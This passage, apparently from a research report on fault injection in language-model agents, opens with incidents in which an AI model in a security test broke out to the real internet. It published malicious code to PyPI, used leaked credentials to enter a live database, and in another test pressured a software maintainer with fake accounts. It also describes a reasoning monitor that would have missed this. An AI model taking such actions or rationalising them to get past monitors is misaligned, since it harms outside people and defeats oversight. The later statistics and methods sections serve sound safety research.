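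In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet about 30 actions into a run of almost 1,900. It had read that someone at the target regularly installed a software package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, so it registered the name and uploaded malicious code. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all probably scanners that security companies use to inspect new software. One system leaked its login details, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

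Throughout the run, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, which was true until it left the exercise. Anthropic tested whether the model could have noticed the change by showing the results of its tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described the result as real for only 1% of its actions, treated it as part of the simulation for 72%, and ignored the question for the other 27%. At one point it wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but at the next action it decided it was probably looking at a simulation.

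Anthropic also ran a new monitor on the record to check the model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. This monitor would have missed the incident because it accepted the premise in the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would have caught it.

The false premise was sometimes about the scope of the exercise rather than whether the target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

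The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar incident in July 2026, again with Mythos 5. This time the testers had deliberately turned on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted. The model took no out-of-scope actions in the other 34 runs, but this doesn't establish whether it held the same premise in those runs.

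### Was the false belief the cause?

If these models attacked because they believed that nobody real was involved, correcting the belief should have stopped them. In August, AISI called its evidence about what the agent had believed "a mixed picture". Both organisations later replayed parts of their incidents with changes. This is a form of fault injection in reverse, because the researchers insert a correction into a run that already contains an error.

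Anthropic first added signs that the target was real to the tool results, such as genuine-looking security certificates. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, these signs raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%, so suspecting that the target was real evidently did not make it less likely to act.

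A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet worked better. When a tool result began with one, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A different, internal model that had broken into real systems in a separate incident stopped in only 5.5% of replays that started from the point where it recognised a real company's name. It stopped every time when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never stopped when the inserted statement was that the internet was simulated.

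In AISI's replays of its own incident, by contrast, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

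The replays took place in a simulated copy of the test, so the model may have correctly disbelieved the statement. That would explain why it continued, but not why it said that real people would be harmed. Its answers also don't reliably show what it believes. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers when asked an ordinary question and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read.

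A correction may also lose much of its effect within a few turns, even though the model can still read it. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that it must not touch any system outside its task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in its prompt, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. In replays without a reminder, the model never stopped.

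The timing in the original PyPI run is harder to explain if a false belief was the only cause. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this most often, in about 88% of answers, shortly after it had committed to the upload. The share fell to about 15% by action 250, although the model had seen more of the real internet by then, and was near zero when it published the package. If believing it was in a simulation had led the model to its decision, it should have been most confident of that belief when it decided. The order suggests that the decision at least strengthened the belief, which the model then used to justify continuing.

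So the premise in the written reasoning may partly result from the plan it seems to support. The statement that reached the internal model's reasoning shows that such a premise can still affect what happens next, but the AISI replays show that correcting it isn't a dependable safeguard.

Pressure to finish the task probably also contributed. The internal model had gone looking for other systems after its assigned target shut down. In another set of replays, Anthropic gave it a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model used the command within four turns in every replay that started when it discovered the target was gone. It used the command within ten turns in only 40% of replays that started later, when it was already debating whether the internet was real.

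## How to rank the stages by vulnerability

A developer who can add only one check to an agent needs to know which stage to protect. Chip designers answer a similar question with the vulnerability factor, the share of faults in a part that become visible errors, and Chai and colleagues have applied it to language models. For agents, the factor has to count unsafe actions instead of all visible errors and leave out those the agent would have taken anyway.

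### A vulnerability factor for agents

For a stage s, the factor is the difference between two probabilities:

V(s) = Pr(unsafe action | fault at s) − Pr(unsafe action | no fault)

If an agent exceeds its owner's payment limit in 12% of runs with a corrupted memory and in 2% of reference runs, the factor for memory is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10. Without the subtraction, an agent that often exceeds the limit even in reference runs would seem vulnerable at every stage.

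A stage can have a factor near zero without coping well with faults, because a fault that crashes the agent also keeps it from doing harm. The factor can even be negative. Rubey and colleagues measured slightly fewer harmful actions with flipped bits than without them in two of their three models, though chance could explain this. Task success should therefore be reported next to the factor.

The first probability should cover only runs in which the fault took effect. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) made a tool unavailable to agents, but the fault took effect in only 71% of runs because the agent had to call that tool to trigger it. Counting the other runs would make the fault look milder than it is. But leaving them out changes the mix of tasks, so the fairest comparison is with reference runs in which the agent called the same tool.

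### From the factor to expected harm

As with the parts of a processor, a developer who wants to rank stages by the harm they cause also needs to know how often faults occur. For agents, the number of tasks that each fault affects matters too:

expected unsafe actions = number of faults × tasks affected per fault × V

Here is an example with invented numbers, per 1,000 tasks:

| Stage | Faults | Tasks affected per fault | Factor | Expected unsafe actions |
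|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Tool reading | 20 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Memory | 2 | 10 | 0.10 | 2.0 |

Planning ranks first by factor but last by expected unsafe actions. Memory ranks first by expected unsafe actions because the agent reads the same wrong note in ten tasks.

The order can change again when unsafe actions from different stages cause different amounts of harm. Suppose an unsafe action costs 3,000 euros on average if it comes from planning, 50 euros if it comes from tool reading and 200 euros if it comes from memory. The expected losses are 900, 40 and 400 euros, so planning ranks first again. Now suppose the owner can reverse any unsafe action that someone notices, and that 10% of those from planning, 50% of those from tool reading and 90% of those from memory go unnoticed. The expected losses fall to 90, 20 and 360 euros, and memory returns to first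 place.

These weights also affect one another. If an owner notices the first overpayment and corrects the note, the fault affects one task instead of ten. Silent faults therefore tend to last longer, which a developer could miss by estimating the two weights separately.

### Finding the weights

Injection experiments can't show how often faults occur in ordinary use, because the experimenter decides how many to inject. Records of failed runs can't show this either, because they leave out faults that the agent masked. But the share of failures that begin at a stage is proportional to how often faults occur there multiplied by how often they cause failure. A developer with a complete record of unsafe runs from ordinary use could therefore rank the stages directly, without injecting faults.

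Ranking the stages is difficult because it requires tracing each failure to a stage. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Claude and the human annotators placed the origin of the failure within one step of each other in 59% of 88 runs. Agreement was 66% on the short, automatically generated runs and 45% on the long ones.

An unsafe run may also have no single origin. *AgentS4D* (2026) examined unsafe runs by 20 agent configurations. In 27% of them, both the agent's assessment of the task and its plan showed problems. Of those runs, 73% also showed problems in tool use, contact with outside systems or the delivered result. A ranking that counted each run against every affected stage would count the same harm several times.

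When a fault occurs also matters, at least for memory. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) altered entries in an agent's working memory during runs that had otherwise succeeded. When the plan was changed just after the agent had written it, the agent followed the false version to the end because it had gathered no evidence to contradict it. The agent often noticed changes made in the middle of a run, but it never recovered when a fact from before a context reset was changed. The paper gives no rates, but the pattern suggests that a single factor for memory would average over very different situations.

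### How many runs a ranking needs

Unsafe actions are often rare, so comparing stages takes many runs. A standard formula gives the number needed at each of two stages with true unsafe rates p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To tell 5% from 8%, an experimenter needs

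7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

runs at each stage. With six stages there are 15 pairs to compare, and a simple correction for that many tests raises the number to about 1,900.

If both stages share the same reference runs, the reference rate doesn't affect which factor is larger, because the experimenter subtracts the same number from both. It can affect the comparison once the factors are weighted. Suppose that in the invented example the agent acted unsafely in 6% of runs with a tool-reading fault and the reference rate was 2%. If the true reference rate were 4%, the factor for tool reading would halve to 0.02, while the factor for planning would drop only from 0.30 to 0.28. An error in the reference rate therefore most distorts the estimates for stages with frequent faults and small factors.

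Published experiments are often much smaller. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) tested five tool faults with 45 runs each. That sample size gives an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of about 25%, and a lower chance if the rates are closer. When a tool kept returning slightly wrong results, the agents gave a wrong answer without warning in 24 of the 45 runs (the text gives 26, but the table adds up to 24). The 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 67%, which is too narrow because the 45 runs covered only five tasks.

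Repeated runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of runs on different tasks. For example, a detector of silent failures in *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) raised no false alarms in 207 checks. If the checks were independent, we could be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate was below 1.4%. But the checks covered only 25 claims, and counting each claim once raises that limit to about 11%.

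For an agent, the correction is to multiply the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of runs per task and r is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and 1,055 runs become about 3,900. Using the same tasks at both stages works in the other direction, since differences between tasks then partly cancel out. For a fixed budget, more tasks usually help more than more repeats.

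### When undisturbed runs disagree

Kraishan's experiment shows how unreliable a single reference run is for agents, which, unlike a processor running the same program on the same data, can give different outputs when they repeat a task. Six models worked on 24 tasks such as booking travel and managing files, and each faulty run contained one tool fault. Kraishan checked whether the final files, bookings and other records exactly matched those from a separate fault-free run by the same model.

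| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state | Drop from the no-fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | – |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 3.7 points |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 23.4 points |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 4.1 points |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 2.9 points |

Two fault-free runs of the same task ended the same way only 63.3% of the time, and this rate varied from 41.7% to 84.4% between models. Only the missing tool had an effect clearly larger than this ordinary variation. When the fault was a wrong value, 39.6% of runs ended differently from the reference run, but 36.7% would have done so without the fault. An experimenter with a single reference run per task might have attributed the full 39.6% to the wrong value.

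By this measure, the wrong value was the least harmful fault, but the measure covers only the state of the environment. If an agent reads a wrong bank balance and repeats it to the owner, no account changes, but the owner is misinformed. *OccuBench* (2026), which scored whether agents completed professional tasks, found that incomplete data lowered completion rates more than timeouts and server errors did. With incomplete data, Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate fell from 71.5% to 53.9%. The two experiments used different faults and tasks, but their opposite orders show why a ranking needs to state which outcome it measures.

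### Predicting the whole from its parts

Testing every stage of every workflow takes a lot of work, so *From Local Errors to System Failures* (November 2026) proposes a shortcut called Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA). The researchers measure how each agent responds to errors, then calculate what a whole team of agents will do. This resembles multiplying error permeabilities along a path, but REPA uses the size of a change instead of the probability that an error passes.

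The researchers run each question twice, once with an injected error and once without. A language model compares the two runs at every agent's input and output and scores the differences from 0 to 1 on four scales: factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to sources and irrelevance.

They then fit two matrices (tables of weights) for each agent:

change in input = A × (injected change, changes in earlier agents' messages)

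change in output = M × change in input

Matrix A describes how errors reach the agent, and M describes what the agent does with them. Since M has a weight for every pair of scales, it can also describe an invented claim that becomes a factual error in the next message. The researchers fit all the weights on one set of questions, allowing no negative values, and keep them fixed for the test.

Finally, they go through the workflow in order, using each agent's predicted output to calculate the next agent's input, until they reach the final answer. They measure only the size of the original change.

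With a single scale and invented weights, the calculation is short. Suppose two agents both read a document with an injected error of size 1. The first passes on 0.6 of it. The second takes 0.2 of the error directly from the document and half of the change in the first agent's message, and passes on 0.4 of the total:

0.4 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.2

The predicted change in the final answer is a fifth of the original change. REPA does the same with four scales and up to several rounds of messages.

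To test the method, the researchers ranked experimental conditions by predicted susceptibility, which is the size of the final change relative to the injected one, and compared that ranking with the measured one. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. REPA averaged 0.84 over three Qwen models. A direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial one without using the intermediate steps, averaged 0.47.

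The comparison probably makes REPA look better than it is, because the direct regression used the same matrix wherever in a workflow the error entered, while REPA takes the entry point into account. A fairer comparison would use a separate regression for each entry point.

REPA is also much better at predicting the order of susceptibilities than their sizes. Its average error was 0.23 on the scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the direct regression's 0.25. On questions about photosynthesis, it had a good rank correlation of 0.82 but an average error of 0.39. A developer who wants to multiply susceptibility by fault frequency needs the sizes to be accurate too.

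REPA predicts changes in content, not failures or harm. The score can register a change even when one false statement replaces another that is equally bad, while a wrong limit in a payment instruction may be a tiny change with serious consequences. The scoring model also received information about the error the researchers meant to inject, with an instruction to ignore it, so it was not fully blind.

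A ranking of single stages doesn't account for flaws in a document that several stages use. In the same experiments, giving a false fact to one agent lowered average accuracy by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points, while giving it to every agent that read the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points. A shared flaw can do far more damage than the factors for those stages would suggest, because no stage has a sound copy to compare it with.

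### What a followed error proves

A high factor for tool reading may mean that the agent ignores evidence against what its tools return, or that it never saw any. *SSCBench* separates these explanations in 1,191 faulty runs of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline.

The researchers tested four faults. They moved the return date of a trip, changed the recorded payment type, changed the chosen option of an ordered item, or blocked a change to a booking while the tool still reported success. For each case, they first confirmed that the agent could find contrary evidence before using the false information, then recorded whether it found that evidence in time.

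The wrong return date fell before the outbound flight, which was in the same tool result, so the agents always had the information to see that the date was wrong. They still relied on it in all 149 runs, which is good evidence that they failed to use information they had.

In the blocked booking change, by contrast, agents relied on the false report of success in 101 of 141 runs. They had already seen contrary evidence in 17 of those runs, saw it afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57. The error propagated in all 101 runs, but only the first 17 support a claim that agents relied on it despite contrary evidence.

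The models also differed in whether they looked at the booking itself. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the unchanged booking and relied on the false report in all 30 runs. GPT-5.6 Luna saw it in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the report in only one. A program that rereads the booking after every change would probably help DeepSeek V4 Pro a great deal but make little difference for GPT-5.6 Luna.

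Small details of the interface also changed the results. When the researchers removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the booking, the number of runs that relied on the false report rose from 76 of 115 to all 115. The stage and the fault were the same, so a factor measured with one interface may not apply to another.

### Judges that react to the fault

Experimenters with thousands of runs to score usually use a language model as the judge. In *SSCBench*, one such judge correctly flagged many of the runs in which the agent had relied on the injected error. But it also wrongly reported reliance in 16 of 20 runs where the agent had not relied on the injected error, compared with 5 of 32 runs with no injected error. The judge apparently responded to the presence of the error, whether or not the agent had used it.

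Subtracting the reference rate doesn't remove this bias, because the bias is much larger in the faulty runs. It can also affect some stages more than others. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) found that model judges often missed unsafe behaviour when the agent acted without announcing it, and mistook tool errors for task failures. Judges might therefore score a planning fault too low if it leads to an unannounced unsafe action, and a broken tool too high if it produces a conspicuous error message.

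Where possible, it's safer to score the final state, such as the bank statement, with a fixed rule. For anything that needs judgement, people should check samples from each stage separately, since high average agreement can hide a large error at one stage.

### Errors without a common size

A flipped bit is the same kind of disturbance anywhere in a processor, but agents have no equivalent unit. A wrong account number in memory, a missing step in a plan and a tool timeout are different kinds of faults, so a higher vulnerability factor for planning may only mean that the experimenter chose a more severe planning fault.

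Numerical scales can hide this problem. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) grades both changes to the task description and tool faults from 0 to 1, but giving two disturbances the same level doesn't make them equal. At 0.2, the task description is reworded, reordered and cluttered, while 15% to 20% of tool calls fail.

Matching edits by size can work when the edits are of a similar kind. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) compared rewording a question with changing its presentation, for instance by reordering sentences. Neither edit changed the correct answer. After they matched the edits by the number of altered characters, rewording still changed the agent's answer 19.7 percentage points more often. Matching by three other measures of size gave gaps between 18.9 and 20.9 points.

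This doesn't solve the problem for wrong facts, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. A better approach is to insert the same false statement at each stage, or to copy the errors that agents naturally make there. The first method tests how each stage handles the same error, the second tests how it handles its usual errors, and the two could give different rankings.

### Would the order hold elsewhere?

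Zhang and Guo also tested whether their results depended on which model wrote the altered questions. They ranked eight combinations of agent model, task set and prompting method by the gap between rewording and presentation changes, and compared the rankings from different writer models. The rank correlation was 0.71 between two Qwen models of different sizes, but 0.14 between the smaller Qwen model and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, so those two rankings had little in common.

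With only eight combinations, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The study also ranked combinations, not stages. Still, anyone who uses one language model to generate all the faults should repeat at least part of the experiment with a different model.

The choice of judge mattered too. On a sample of decisions, a second judge's agreement with the first was only 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By the second judge's verdicts, rewording did more damage in 20 of 36 combinations, compared with 64 of 68 in the main analysis. Zhang and Guo also tested an eleventh model that they had kept aside. In the cases where they expected the largest gap, the average gap was about one point, compared with 13 points in the original data.

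Broad differences seem more stable than fine rankings. In the tool-fault tests by Mazumder and Lia, all five agents did worst on plausible but faulty data. But each agent faced only ten scenarios per fault type. If an agent passes five of ten, its true pass rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%, so these tests can't support a finer ranking of the twelve fault types.

Hardware engineers don't have universal rankings either. *BitIR* (2026) injected comparable faults into the same programs on graphics processors from three manufacturers. On one program, the faults mostly made NVIDIA processors fail visibly, while Intel and AMD processors finished with wrong results. Hardware engineers' main advantage is that they can easily repeat the measurement for each chip and program. Agent developers would have to repeat it for each combination of model, tools and tasks.

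### Average faults and chosen faults

Everything so far concerns the average over many faults, which suits accidents but not attacks. If F is the set of faults that can occur at a stage, the two cases call for different factors:

average factor = mean of V(f) over all f in F

worst-case factor = largest V(f) for any f in F

Suppose one of 1,000 possible edits to a tool result always causes an unsafe payment and the others are harmless. The average factor is 0.001 and the worst-case factor is 1. Random testing could easily overlook this edit. The chance that 1,055 random injections all miss it is

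0.999^1055 ≈ 0.35

and if one of them does hit it, the experimenter sees a single unsafe run that looks like bad luck. Rubey and colleagues found their harmful pair of bit flips by rerunning a suspicious fault on all the tasks, which is a sensible second step for any such case.

To rank stages by their vulnerability to attack, a developer should search for the worst fault at each stage and consider who could introduce it. The number of attacks also matters, but past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones because attackers switch to methods that work. The worst fault found gives only a lower limit on the possible damage, because a better attacker may find something worse.

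The ranking also depends on whether we count an attack at the stage where it enters or the stage where the damage appears. Shahriar and colleagues point out that these can differ. A hostile note may enter when the agent writes to its memory, surface when the agent retrieves it, and change an action several turns later. Developers can use a ranking by entry point to decide what to keep out, and a ranking by where the damage appears to decide where to place the last check before an action.

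### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have injected matched faults at every stage of one language-model agent and counted the unsafe actions. The *S³* benchmark comes closest. In it, Xiao and colleagues introduced the same hazard at six stages, but the form of the fault changed with the stage. For instance, they planted a hazardous request and a matching plan in memory, and used a trigger word to corrupt planning.

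*Alpha* (2026) injects calibrated faults into a simulated robot's perception, movement and data exchange, and tests a language model and a scripted controller under the same faults. If both fail, the faults may have made the task impossible, whereas a failure by the model alone suggests a weakness in its planning. However, the study doesn't inject faults into the model's plans, memory or reasoning.

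A full study could use the invoice agent. The owner's limit is 2,000 euros, and the experimenter puts the same false limit of 3,000 into the memory, the plan, a tool result or the reasoning. The agent then has to handle an invoice for 2,480 euros, and the bank statement shows whether it paid without permission. The action stage needs a separate test of whether anything stops the payment, because a corrupted action would already be the forbidden payment.

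Interrupting a run could also change the agent's behaviour, whatever the inserted text contains. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) controls for this in a study of security agents by comparing runs with a helpful message, a placebo of the same length, and no message. For the invoice agent, the placebo could be an equally long edit that leaves the limit at 2,000. Subtracting the unsafe rate in the placebo runs from the rate in the runs with the false limit would isolate the effect of the false limit.

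The experiment would need 1,055 runs with false edits and 1,055 with placebos at each of four stages, plus 1,055 undisturbed runs, for a total of 9,495. That is about 40% more than the 6,814 runs in the bit-flip study by Rubey and colleagues, and it does not include any correction for repeated tasks or multiple comparisons.
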